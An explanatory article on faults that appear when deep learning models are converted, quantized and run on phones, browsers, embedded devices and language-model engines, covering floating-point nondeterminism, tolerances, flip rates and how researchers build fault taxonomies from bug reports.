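# Platform-dependent faults in deployed deep learning models and what they mean for safety assurance

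## What happens to a model between training and a user's device?

A deep learning model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a sequence of calculations that uses them to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object it shows. Developers set the weights by training the model, mostly on servers and in a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, and then measure how often it gives the right answer. They then deploy the model, which means putting it where people will use it. *A Comprehensive Study on Challenges in Deploying Deep Learning Based Software* (2020) found that servers were the most popular destination and that demand was rising for deployment to phones and browsers.

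Before a model runs on a user's phone or in a browser, several programs rewrite, shrink and compile it, and each can introduce a fault. The app may then crash, slow down or give wrong answers, even though the original model still works correctly on the developer's server. Developers' measurements of the original are therefore evidence for the safety of the user's copy only to the extent that the two behave alike.

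### One image classifier, three destinations

PyTorch's model library includes ResNet-18, a small network that scores a picture of 224 by 224 pixels against 1,000 categories. Suppose a company wants to run it in an Android app, on a web page, and on an embedded computer that sits above a conveyor belt and keeps the same hardware for years. On the company's server, the model runs inside PyTorch, and the same Python code prepares the pictures as during training. This server version is the reference implementation, and the company judges every other copy against its outputs.

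**Export.** In PyTorch the model exists as Python code, which the three destinations will not run. PyTorch's export function traces this code and records what it computes as a graph of operators. An operator is one computing step, such as a matrix multiplication or a convolution (which slides a small filter over the picture). Python features that depend on the data, such as branches and changing input sizes, can make export or a later step fail. Before exporting, the developer also has to switch the model from training to evaluation mode. *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) describes developers who used the training graph by mistake and got errors about operators that the phone software did not support.

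**Conversion.** A converter is a program that rewrites a trained model into the format needed by another runtime, the software that loads a model and executes its operators. For the phone and the browser, the company can use Google's converter for PyTorch models, which writes a single .tflite file. Google's *LiteRT for Web with LiteRT.js* shows how to convert ResNet-18 in a few lines of code. The older route from PyTorch to a browser used two intermediate formats to reach TensorFlow.js, Google's earlier browser library.

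Besides changing the file format, converters and the optimizers that work with them remove operations that only training needs, merge neighbouring operators, and precompute whatever does not depend on the input. The converted model's inputs and outputs may also differ in order, name or memory layout, and Google tells developers moving from TensorFlow.js to check for all three. A change in layout is easy to miss because a flat list of pixel values has the same length even when the values are in the wrong order.

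A model can also reach the embedded computer through Meta's runtime, ExecuTorch. *ExecuTorch* (Nachin, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes how the runtime keeps PyTorch's graph and reduces it to a set of fewer than 300 core operators, each with a stated number type and memory layout. Developers can run this reduced graph inside PyTorch before shipping, and the runtime's makers promise that a phone's accelerator will then match it "almost exactly". If part of the graph goes to a chip vendor's compiler, the match also depends on the vendor producing an equivalent computation, as ExecuTorch's rules require.

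**Quantization.** Training normally uses 32-bit numbers. Quantization stores or computes them with fewer bits, to save memory and time, and some accelerators cannot handle anything else. Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021), in *ML-EXray*, give the simplest 8-bit scheme, which maps each value $x$ to a whole number $q$ between 0 and 255 and later maps it back to an approximation $x'$:

$$q = \mathrm{uint8}\!\left(\frac{x-\min}{\max-\min}\times 255\right), \qquad x' = \frac{q}{255}\,(\max-\min)+\min$$

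Here min and max are the ends of the range of values. Suppose the values at one point in the network run from −1 to 1, and the program rounds to the nearest whole number. Then 0.30 becomes 166 and 0.31 becomes 167, so they stay distinct. The quantization tool finds the range from sample pictures, and one unusual picture can widen it to −10 to 10. Then 0.30 and 0.31 both become 131, which converts back to roughly 0.27. If the sample is too small, ordinary values fall outside the range and the program clips them to 0 or 255.

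Quantization can also go wrong when all the weights in a layer share one minimum and maximum, because a filter with much smaller weights than its neighbours can become all zeros. Giving each filter its own range avoids this. Qiu and colleagues mention a large social media company that found some well-trained networks did not work on particular chips after quantization.

**Compilation and choice of backend.** Someone still has to turn the operators into instructions for a particular processor. The part of a runtime that executes operators on one kind of hardware, or through one interface, is a backend, and most runtimes have several. The three destinations differ a good deal here:

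- On the phone, the runtime is Google's LiteRT. Wang, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *LiteRT*, explain that the developer can compile the model in advance for known chips or leave the compiling to the phone. LiteRT can use the neural processing unit (NPU), a chip built for such models, and falls back to the graphics processor (GPU) or the ordinary processor (CPU) if it must. Even on the GPU it has two ways in: it takes the interface OpenCL where the phone offers it and OpenGL where it does not.
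- In the browser, LiteRT.js compiles the model after the page has loaded it. The developer names a backend: WebGPU for the graphics processor, the emerging WebNN for NPUs, or WebAssembly, a format in which browsers execute compiled code on the CPU. The developer can allow a fallback, but only to the CPU.
- For the embedded computer, ExecuTorch settles nearly everything beforehand. A partitioner finds the parts of the graph that the accelerator supports, the vendor's compiler translates those, and the CPU gets the rest.

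With on-device compilation, the user's phone produces the finished instructions, so the developer can have tested them only on devices with the same chip and system software. According to InfoQ's *Apple Launches Core AI for Apple-Silicon Optimized On-Device Generative AI* (2026), Apple's newest runtime works this way by default, specializing a model to the hardware and operating system version when an app first loads it.

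**Packaging and loading.** The Android app includes the .tflite file and either bundles the LiteRT library or uses the copy of the runtime in Google Play services. The web page downloads the model file and the runtime's WebAssembly files. The embedded computer receives a .pte file, which is essentially a list of instructions that either call one operator or pass a whole block to the accelerator. The developer can link in only the operators the model needs.

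**Input preparation.** All three programs have to turn a camera image into the numbers that the model takes as input. Developers usually have to rewrite the code for this, because the original is in the training pipeline, outside the model. Qiu and colleagues describe the steps for an Android classifier. The app extracts red, green and blue values from the camera's native format, shrinks the image, converts whole numbers to fractions and turns the picture the right way up. Any of these steps can differ from training. Some models take the colours in the order red-green-blue and others in reverse. MobileNet, a popular network for phones, takes values from −1 to 1, while DenseNet takes values from 0 to 1. If a model built for the wider range receives the narrower one, its input is in effect a washed-out picture, and recognition continues but only partly works.

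**Inference and reading the output.** The runtime executes the operators in order and fills an array with 1,000 scores. The app copies that array out of the accelerator's memory if necessary, finds the highest score and looks up the label. The app's code can also be wrong, for instance if its labels are in a different order from those used in training.

### The runtimes in use in 2026

Much of the research on deployment faults dates from 2020 to 2022 and concerns TensorFlow Lite, Core ML and TensorFlow.js. All three still exist but now have successors.

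Google renamed TensorFlow Lite to LiteRT in September 2024, when *TensorFlow Lite is now LiteRT* (2024) reported that the runtime was on 2.7 billion devices. Existing packages still work, but new features go only to LiteRT, according to Google's migration guide. The Swift and Objective-C kits for iPhone apps remain in the TensorFlow Lite packages, and the model format is still .tflite. For many apps, the change amounts to a new package name, so faults found in TensorFlow Lite may remain in LiteRT.

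Apple's documentation more or less divides the work between Core ML and Core AI, which Apple announced in June 2026, although InfoQ calls Core AI the official successor to Core ML. According to Apple's *Core AI* documentation, the new framework is available from version 27 of Apple's operating systems, and developers of decision trees and other non-neural models should use Core ML. Apple's *Core ML* documentation still covers neural networks too, and refers developers to Core AI for the latest architectures.

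Google released LiteRT.js, which runs .tflite models in browsers, on 9 July 2026. Its *LiteRT.js* announcement describes the library as an evolution from TensorFlow.js that replaces slower JavaScript with native code. An existing TensorFlow.js program can use LiteRT.js to run the model while still preparing the inputs and handling the outputs itself, so many web pages will probably use both for some time.

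| Runtime | Maker | Where it runs models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LiteRT | Google | Android first, also iOS, desktop and small devices |
| Core AI, Core ML | Apple | Apple devices |
| ExecuTorch | Meta | Microcontrollers, wearables, phones, desktops |
| ONNX Runtime | Microsoft | Many systems, from models in the ONNX exchange format |
| LiteRT.js, TensorFlow.js | Google | Browsers |
| LiteRT-LM | Google | Language models on phones and other local devices |
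| llama.cpp | Open-source project | Language models on local machines |
| MLX | Apple | Language models and experiments on Apple hardware |
| vLLM | Open-source project | Language models, mainly on servers |

People often call a language model's runtime an inference engine. Wang and colleagues report that one such engine, LiteRT-LM, runs Google's small Gemini Nano model in Chrome and on the Pixel Watch. Nachin and colleagues point out that llama.cpp and vLLM are fast because they are written for particular model architectures, which requires a complete reimplementation of the model outside the training framework. A developer who uses either engine relies on that reimplementation to compute the same thing as the original.

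### Faults that depend on the platform

A platform here means the full combination of hardware, driver, operating system, browser (if there is one), runtime, backend and numerical precision that executes a model. The same hardware can therefore host several platforms. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) draws on an experiment by Ratul and colleagues, who ran three image classifiers under five frameworks on the same embedded computer, an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin. By this definition, they used at least five platforms.

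A platform-dependent fault is a defect in software or configuration whose symptom appears on some platforms but not others, given the same trained model and input. The symptom is what a user or developer observes, and the root cause is the defect that produces it. In one case collected by Chen and colleagues, a developer converted a model to TensorFlow Lite and got worse results than before. The root cause of this symptom was a faulty conversion function in TensorFlow 1.10, and upgrading to 1.11 fixed it. No one could have identified the cause from the symptom alone, because a badly chosen quantization range or a mix-up of colours would have looked much the same.

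Some faults stop a program from working, but the user can see that it has failed. Quan, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding the Faults of JavaScript-Based Deep Learning Systems*, cite a program that crashed on a 2018 MacBook Pro with a message that the machine did not support WebGL, the older browser interface to the graphics processor.

A silent fault yields a wrong result without a crash or an error message. *TensorFlow.js*, the paper that introduced the library of that name, describes one. Programmers often compute log(*x* + ε) instead of log(*x*), with a tiny ε such as 0.00000001, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Graphics processors in phones worked with 16-bit numbers, which cannot represent a value that small. On iPhones, the browser interface reported this limit. Chrome on Android accepted 32-bit numbers whatever precision the hardware used, so ε became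 0 and no longer protected against log(0). The developers fixed this by choosing ε to suit each device.

The definition also supplies a test, which is to run the same trained model on the same input on two platforms. If the symptom appears on only one, and a defect explains it, the fault is platform-dependent. (Small differences can come from rounding alone, without any defect.) By contrast, a model trained on too few pictures of cracked bottles will miss the same cracked bottle on the server, the phone and the conveyor belt, and changing the runtime will not help.

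What the test can catch depends partly on where the input begins. If both platforms receive the original photograph, a colour mix-up in the Android preparation code shows up as a difference between their outputs. If both receive the already prepared array of numbers, the test misses it. Running the test both ways tells the developer whether to look for a fault in the preparation code or in a later stage.

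The choice of platforms also limits what a comparison can detect. The phone and browser in this example load the same .tflite file, so a converter error would affect both, and they could agree on a wrong answer. Only a comparison with the reference implementation would expose the error. *AIPC* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to port PyTorch models, treats a successful conversion and build as insufficient and requires automated checks against reference outputs for symptoms such as all-zero results.

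## When is a different answer on another device a fault?

A model's outputs on a phone rarely match those of the reference implementation to the last digit. Different platforms round their calculations at different points, so two correct programs can produce slightly different scores from the same weights and picture. Most of these differences are harmless, but some change the answer and some come from a defect, and the size of a difference is a poor guide to which kind it is.

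### Why the order of addition matters

Models calculate with floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. The larger a number is, the wider the gap to the next one that the format can hold. In the usual 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, and this makes the result of a sum depend on where the brackets go:

$$(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1$$

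$$100{,}000{,}000 + (-100{,}000{,}000 + 1) = 0$$

In the second line, the bracket should come to −99,999,999. The format cannot represent that number, so the computer rounds it to −100,000,000 and the 1 is lost. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that moving the brackets can change the result. A mathematical proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for the program that runs.

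Cancellation inside a model is usually less severe, but many platforms compute with far fewer digits. The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only 7 binary digits after the leading one, so consecutive values just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time loses both, and the total is 1. In 32-bit arithmetic both orders give the same result.

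The other common 16-bit format, float16, keeps 10 binary digits after the leading one, and the 32-bit format keeps 23. Each extra digit halves the rounding error. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari, 2026) measured how far a model's scores moved when the number of prompts processed together changed. They moved 8 times as far in bfloat16 as in float16, and 8,192 times as far in float16 as in 32-bit arithmetic, as the digit counts predict (2³ and 2¹³).

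### From a rounding error to a different answer

Suppose the model above the conveyor belt gives a bottle a score of 8.02 for "cracked" and 8.00 for "intact". In 32-bit arithmetic it picks "cracked". Between 8 and 16, bfloat16 values are 0.0625 apart, so both scores round to 8.00 and the choice depends on how the program breaks ties. Many programs take whichever label comes first in the list, so the cracked bottle passes if "intact" is listed first.

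Had the scores been 8.02 and 5, no rounding error of this size could have mattered. In general, if the top score leads the runner-up by a margin *m* and no score moves by more than δ, the lead shrinks by at most 2δ, so the top choice is safe as long as *m* is larger than 2δ. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) applies a similar idea to quantized reward models, which score other models' answers. It treats the effect of quantization on a comparison as random noise with standard deviation σ:

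$$P(\text{flip} \mid m) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Under this formula, the chance of a changed decision is 50% for an exact tie, 16% for a margin of 1σ and about 2% for a margin of 2σ. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 88.9% of the changed decisions had margins below 2σ.

A language model makes a choice like this at every token, a word or piece of a word, and each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another run on the same question. The two runs continued different texts from that word on. Both used greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most probable token, so people tend to expect identical output. The problem remains when tokens are drawn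 at random. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the probabilities themselves fluctuate, especially those in the middle of the range.

*MarginGate* (2026) reports that changing the batch size altered between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens, counting each text only up to its first difference. Even a small rate per token makes a change likely somewhere in a long answer. If each token independently has a 0.3% chance of changing, a 300-token answer has a 59% chance of at least one change, and a 1,000-token answer has a 95% chance. The change may be only a synonym that leaves the conclusion the same.

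### Where the variation comes from

A graphics processor adds a long list of numbers by splitting it into blocks, summing the blocks in parallel and combining the partial sums. The split depends on the chip, the software library and the shape of the data. Some software times several arrangements when it runs and uses the fastest. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran such a search on three NVIDIA GPUs. The selected arrangement was the same on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes, and repeating the search on one GPU changed the selection for one shape. NVIDIA's matrix units also round internally in ways that the company does not document and that vary between generations.

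Most of this variation is repeatable. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) got results identical to the last bit by fixing the GPU model, software, quantization and batch size. The exception was some code for integer-quantized models that adds partial sums in whatever order they finish.

A runtime may also fuse two operators into one, which can skip a rounding step. Suppose a device computes 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 to three significant digits. With separate operators, the product 1.5129 rounds to 1.51, and the subtraction gives 0. A fused operator rounds only at the end and gives 0.0029. Results also vary for functions such as exponentials, because chips approximate them and the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic does not prescribe their results.

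Many platforms mix precisions, for instance by storing weights in 16 bits and summing in 32. Cooper and colleagues point out that even in matrix multiplications labelled 32-bit, modern NVIDIA GPUs typically round the inputs to 10 binary digits unless the developer turns this off. A mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit steps caused one of the faults that Anthropic found in its servers in 2025.

On a server, an answer can also depend on other people's requests, because the server processes several requests together as a batch, and the batch size affects how the library splits the sums. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company quoted on Willison's blog (2025), says nearly all hosted language models give inconsistent answers primarily because the load, and with it the batch size, varies. A phone with a single user avoids this effect but not every similar one. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026)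 sent each request alone and got exact repeats as long as the engine did not reuse stored work from earlier prompts. Reuse changed the answers because it changes how many tokens the engine processes in one pass, and quantization made the effect larger.

In Cankaya's comparisons, quantization and numerical precision changed a model's internal values the most. The code for attention (the step that relates each token to the others) had the next largest effect, followed by the GPU model, and then batch size and a few other settings.

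Phones also differ in their lenses, sensors and image processors, and they compress photographs in different formats. Two phones therefore produce different photographs of the same bottle, and if the model gives different answers for them, that may only show that it is sensitive to small changes in a picture. Two phones can even decode the same JPEG file into slightly different pixels. A defect in that decoding would count as a platform-dependent fault, because both phones start from the same file.

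### How often do devices disagree?

*Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon, Pergament and colleagues, 2020) reports an early measurement on phones. The researchers used five mounted phones to photograph the same pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks on a computer screen in a darkened room. A single copy of MobileNetV2 then classified all the photographs. Its accuracy was similar for every phone, between 59% and 64%. Yet for 14–17% of the pictures, it classified at least one phone's photograph correctly and at least one other phone's incorrectly.

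The researchers then tested possible causes. When two image-editing programs, standing in for phones' image processors, converted the same raw photographs, 14% of the pictures got both a right and a wrong answer. Saving the photographs in four different file formats gave 9.7%. When five other phones ran the model on identical files, the figure was 0.64%, apparently because two of the phones decoded JPEGs differently. With PNG files it fell to zero, so the processors running the model had no measurable effect in that experiment.

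Assuming the same of newer chips would be risky. *MLVC* (2026), a paper on a neural video codec meant to run on many kinds of device, checked 16-bit arithmetic against IEEE 754. Most runtime and device combinations complied on CPUs and GPUs, but all the NPUs tested deviated in multiplication and rounding. But *Mobile AI Factory* (2026) found little effect on overall scores when its small task-specific language models moved from a server GPU to a OnePlus 15 phone with the same engine. On a scale from 0 to 1, most scores changed by about 0.002 or less, and the largest change was 0.016, for spam detection. These scores are for whole tasks, so they don't show how many individual messages changed category.

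Long answers from language models diverge much more often. Cooper and colleagues gave three models maths and science questions on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs, using greedy decoding in bfloat16. Depending on the model and the test, the text differed between at least two of the GPUs on 31% to 100% of the questions. An existing method that calculates in 32 bits reduced this to at most 0.51%. Anyone repeating the experiment could be misled by one model's prompt template, which inserts the current date. Runs on different days therefore received different prompts, and this alone made the GPUs appear to disagree on up to 37.6% of questions.

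Different text often leads to the same final answer. Yuan and colleagues tested models in 12 set-ups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. For one reasoning model on a set of maths problems, over 90% of responses diverged at some point in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. Its accuracy on those problems had a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point across the set-ups. On AIME'24, a competition test, the standard deviation was 9.15 points, but the test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

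Some gaps are too large and too one-sided for rounding to explain. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) ran the same models on the same GPU type in six inference engines. With Llama 3.1 8B, five engines scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on a set of maths problems, and the sixth, Ollama, scored 73.3%. Because the other five agree so closely, the gap probably comes from something different about Ollama or its settings.

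### Breaking a specification

A developer might call a difference a fault if it breaks a stated specification, exceeds a stated tolerance, or changes a decision that matters. All three criteria are hard to apply to quantization, because the developer expects it to change some answers.

A different answer is a fault if it violates the specification of what the software must compute. If the specification prescribes 8-bit arithmetic with a given range, a chip that turns 0.30 into 0.27 may be working correctly. But the chip is faulty if it rounds in a way the specification forbids, even if no user notices. To apply this criterion to a quantized model, the developer has to compare it with another implementation of the same quantized arithmetic, because a comparison with the 32-bit original can't separate the intended effects of quantization from mistakes.

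Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, make a similar distinction, describing changed answers from a quantized model as a trade-off for saving memory, but changed answers from a restarted server with identical settings as a defect. Calling the latter a defect seems too strict unless the engine's makers have promised identical results. Specifications rarely fix the order in which numbers are added, so two platforms can give different answers while both comply.

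Other requirements are so obvious that nobody writes them down. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers and varied the conditions in which they ran. One condition was the amount of padding, the filler tokens that bring short texts up to a common length. Changing it changed about 10% of the predicted labels, all in classifiers based on GPT-2, an older language model. The padding had shifted the position numbers of the real words, so the model received a different input. Numbering only the real words removed the effect. Most people would call this a fault, and a one-line requirement that padding must not affect the result would have settled whether it was one.

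### Exceeding a tolerance

A tolerance is the largest difference that a developer has agreed to accept. For numerical outputs it often takes the form

$$|y' - y| \le a + r\,|y|$$

where *y* is the reference output, *y′* is the output on the other platform, *a* is a fixed allowance and *r* is a relative one. A tolerance can also apply to decisions, for example that no more than 0.5% of them may change.

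One way to choose the limit is to measure how much the answers vary without any quantization. Blagojevich and Sunderland did this for two models that choose from fixed options, such as 77 possible requests from a bank customer. The table shows how many of the same 2,400 decisions changed.

| What changed | 9-billion-parameter model | 27-billion-parameter model |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Restart of llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
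| Restart of vLLM, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, 8-bit | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 4-bit | 20 | 22 |
| Different engine, 16-bit | 6–8 | 13–16 |
| Batch of 8 instead of 1 | 8 | 15 |
| Different code for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |
| 8-bit quantization, llama.cpp | 21 | 25 |
| 8-bit quantization, vLLM | 51 | 39 |
| 4-bit quantization, llama.cpp | 139 | 84 |
| 4-bit quantization, vLLM | 139 | 136 |

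Quantization to 4 bits clearly changed more decisions than anything else, but the effect of 8-bit quantization in llama.cpp was barely distinguishable from that of the noisiest restart. The noise itself is hard to measure, since a third start of the larger 4-bit model in vLLM differed from the second in 4 decisions but from the first in 22. The experiment covered two related models on one kind of device, so the numbers won't transfer directly to a phone.

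The table suggests that a developer needs two limits, one for how much the quantized model may differ from the original and a much tighter one for how much the same quantized model may differ between platforms. A single limit loose enough to allow 4-bit quantization, say 6% of decisions changed, would also allow a faulty backend that changed 2% of them.

No numerical tolerance above zero guarantees identical decisions. Cooper and colleagues found that the share of tokens at risk of changing falls in proportion to the numerical error but does not reach zero at any particular precision. Conversely, Kasa and colleagues found conditions that shifted the probabilities by tens of percentage points but changed almost no labels. Such shifts are harmless if an app only shows the top label, but they matter if it acts only when the probability is above 90%.

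### Changing a decision that matters

The third criterion depends on how people use the output. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) ran one small language model on two NVIDIA GPUs and got different tokens in about 58% of calls. The researchers then recomputed nine of the study's main results from the second GPU's outputs, and every verdict stayed the same. The differences didn't matter for their purposes, but a single changed label on a cracked bottle might matter to an inspection system.

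By this criterion, the developer's intent makes no difference. Letting a cracked bottle through is still an error when the cause is 4-bit weights that the developer chose deliberately. Quantization can therefore be unacceptable for a particular use even when every chip has followed its specification.

The criterion needs some care when the original model's answer was close to a guess. For Blagojevich and Sunderland's smaller model, the questions on which the original was less than 70% confident made up 16% of the set but accounted for at least 86% of the changed answers in every quantized version. Changes to confident answers are rarer and a better reason to investigate. One 4-bit version changed 11 of the 18,125 answers that the original gave with at least 90% confidence.

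A changed decision also does not prove a defect, because ordinary rounding can change the outcome when the top two scores are nearly equal. If rounding is the only cause, there is no bug to fix, and the remedy may be to send such cases to a person.

### Why average accuracy can hide changed answers

Accuracy counts how many answers are right, so newly wrong answers and newly right ones cancel out. Blagojevich and Sunderland's larger model answered 31,275 questions before and after 4-bit quantization in llama.cpp. Accuracy fell by 0.02 percentage points, a net loss of six correct answers, but 1,000 answers changed. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another.

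This close balance is less of a coincidence than it looks, because a small fraction of many right answers can offset a larger fraction of a few wrong ones. The original was right 83.7% of the time, which means that quantization changed about 1.7% of its right answers and 11% of its wrong ones. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), by Dutta and colleagues, had already found that wrong answers change at least twice as often as right ones, because they tend to have smaller margins. It calls changed answers "flips" and reports flip rates of 12–30% on multi-step maths problems, compared with 2–4% on easier trivia questions. Changes also largely offset each other in the reward models, where one 4-bit version changed 2.68% of its decisions while its accuracy fell by a statistically insignificant 0.34 points.

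A developer can count flips without knowing the right answers, because this only involves comparing the outputs of the two copies. The developer can therefore run the check on unlabelled photographs from the conveyor belt. Someone then has to look only at the bottles on which the copies disagree.

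## How do researchers build a taxonomy of these faults?

Comparing two copies of a model can show that they disagree on a particular input, but researchers need hundreds of cases to learn what usually goes wrong. They get most of these cases from developers' public requests for help. They read the requests and sort the faults into a taxonomy, a hierarchy of categories based on symptoms, root causes or fixes.

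Chen and colleagues did this for phones in 2021, and Quan and colleagues for browsers in 2022. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers the engines that run language models. Its procedure closely resembles the phone study's, and the two papers have two authors in common. In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) studied mistakes in building and training models rather than in deploying them. But they also interviewed developers, and learned how much the public reports had missed.

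### Choosing and filtering the reports

Most of the data comes from GitHub, where software projects keep their code in repositories and users file reports called issues. Quan and colleagues found 924 repositories that mentioned TensorFlow.js. They dropped those in unsuitable programming languages, those without issues, and those with fewer than 10 stars and forks in total (stars are users' bookmarks, and forks are their copies of the code). They then removed tutorials and books by hand. This left 72 repositories: TensorFlow.js itself, 13 libraries built on it and 58 apps.

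These repositories contained 3,859 issues. An automatic filter dropped unanswered issues, issues about versions from before 2020, and any library or app issue that contained none of 147 relevant words, such as "WebGL". The researchers read the remaining 1,293 and discarded unclear or irrelevant ones, which left 684. Sixteen of these described two faults each, so there were 700 faults in total.

Some filter of this kind is necessary, because when Humbatova and colleagues checked 100 of the issues and code changes they had collected, 97 had nothing to do with deep learning frameworks. But a word list will also drop a real fault that someone describes in everyday language, such as "the app gets everything wrong on my tablet".

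About 52% of the 684 issues in the final set come from the TensorFlow.js repository, 43% from the libraries and only 5% from the 58 apps, which is less than one issue per app. The taxonomy is therefore based mostly on problems that developers reported to the makers of their tools, with few reports from people who only use the apps.

Chen and colleagues also searched Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They started with 303 questions and 795 GitHub issues about TensorFlow Lite and Core ML, and kept 287 posts that described 304 faults.

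Liu and colleagues picked the five open-source engines with the most GitHub stars from a community list. The projects had labelled 2,488 closed issues as bugs, too many to read, so the researchers drew a separate random sample for each engine. They took 125 of 184 reports for llama.cpp and 292 of 1,200 for vLLM. They read all 958 sampled reports and kept 929.

A llama.cpp report was therefore almost three times as likely to enter the sample as a vLLM report. Percentages of the 929 bugs can differ from percentages of the 2,488 reports unless researchers weight the engines to correct for this. The number of reports is also a poor guide to an engine's quality. Llama.cpp had nearly twice as many stars as vLLM but less than a sixth as many labelled bugs, perhaps partly because its developers use the label less often.

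### Labelling the faults

Chen et al., Quan et al. and Liu et al. each began with a pilot on a random half of their reports. In each study, two researchers read these reports and gave each fault a short description, or code. They then grouped similar codes into categories, which they revised as they read on. This method, called open coding, draws the categories from the material instead of a list drawn up beforehand.

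In one vLLM report, a user could not load a quantized model, and Liu and colleagues coded the symptom as a crash during inference or serving. Root causes take more work to identify because users often don't know them. For another vLLM report, they found the code change that fixed the problem. The change stopped the engine from reserving a block of working memory on every GPU, so they coded the root cause as incorrect allocation in the engine's resource manager. The whole analysis took more than 500 hours.

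The two researchers then labelled the other half independently, setting aside any fault that fitted no existing category. A third researcher helped them settle disagreements and decide whether the faults they had set aside needed new categories.

This design is still in use. *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (2025) also splits its reports in half. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (2025) uses a 40% pilot and adapts categories from earlier studies. Adapting categories makes its results easier to compare with those studies, but may lead researchers to force a new kind of fault into an old category. In *Understanding LLM-Centric Challenges for Deep Learning Frameworks* (2025), every annotator labels every report, which takes longer but shows where annotators disagree across the whole set.

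Researchers have not read enough reports if new categories keep appearing. Humbatova and colleagues stopped when a round of labelling produced no new upper-level categories. But they added 13 lowest-level categories from the 48 relevant items in that round, so they would almost certainly have found others by reading more. Chen and colleagues added five categories after their pilot, three for symptoms and two for fixes.

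Liu and colleagues needed no new category for the 464 reports in the second half of their data. When something happens zero times in *n* random trials, a rough 95% upper limit for its frequency is 3/*n*, which here means about 0.6% of reports needing a new category. This limit applies only to closed, labelled reports from the same five engines up to December 2024. It also depends on how broad the categories are, since almost any report fits a category like "Others", which Chen and colleagues used for rare or unclear symptoms.

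### Measuring agreement

Two people who label reports at random will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement in these studies, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose two raters label 200 reports, and each marks 120 of them (60%) as crashes. They agree on 105 crashes and 65 other faults, so their observed agreement is 170 out of 200, or 85%. If they had guessed in the same proportions, both would have said "crash" 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both would have said "other" 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Chance agreement is therefore 52%, and

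$$\kappa = \frac{0.85-0.52}{1-0.52} \approx 0.69$$

Chen and colleagues report a κ of 0.819 for symptoms and 0.743 for fixes. Liu and colleagues report 0.927 for symptoms and 0.873 for root causes. Humbatova and colleagues don't report κ, but they resolved conflicts over 111 of their 1,059 items, or about 10%.

Quan and colleagues report the most informative κ values, which they give as percentages. They split the second half of their issues into five rounds of about 70. In the first round κ was only about 39%, although the two labellers had just built the categories together. They discussed every disagreement with the arbitrator, and κ rose to 70% in the second round and, after more discussion, to over 90% in the remaining three. A simple average of the five rounds is between 76% and 82%. The later values show that two people can label consistently after long discussion, but a newcomer who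 has only the written definitions might agree with them no better than they agreed with each other in the first round.

Raters can reach a high kappa and still be wrong. If a developer's comment blames the wrong component, both raters may believe it and choose the same incorrect root cause. Kappa also depends heavily on how common a label is. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) reports 96.6% agreement on one label but a kappa close to zero, because nearly every bug report had that label. If both annotators used it for 98.3% of bug reports, they would agree about 96.7% of the time by chance alone.

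Small samples are another problem. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classifies 156 serious incidents at Microsoft and reports a κ of 0.89, but that value is based on only 31 incidents and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.00.

### What the selection rules leave out

Kappa covers only the reports that reached the raters, and the studies used quite different rules to select them.

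| | Phones | Browsers | Language-model engines | Building models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sources | Stack Overflow, GitHub | GitHub | GitHub | Stack Overflow, GitHub, interviews |
| Material labelled | 287 posts | 684 issues | 929 reports | 1,059 items, 20 interviews |
| Faults | 304 | 700 | 929 | 375 |
| Bugs in the framework or engine itself | Left out | Included | Only these | Left out |
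| Unresolved reports | Left out | Unanswered ones left out | Open ones left out | Left out for Stack Overflow |

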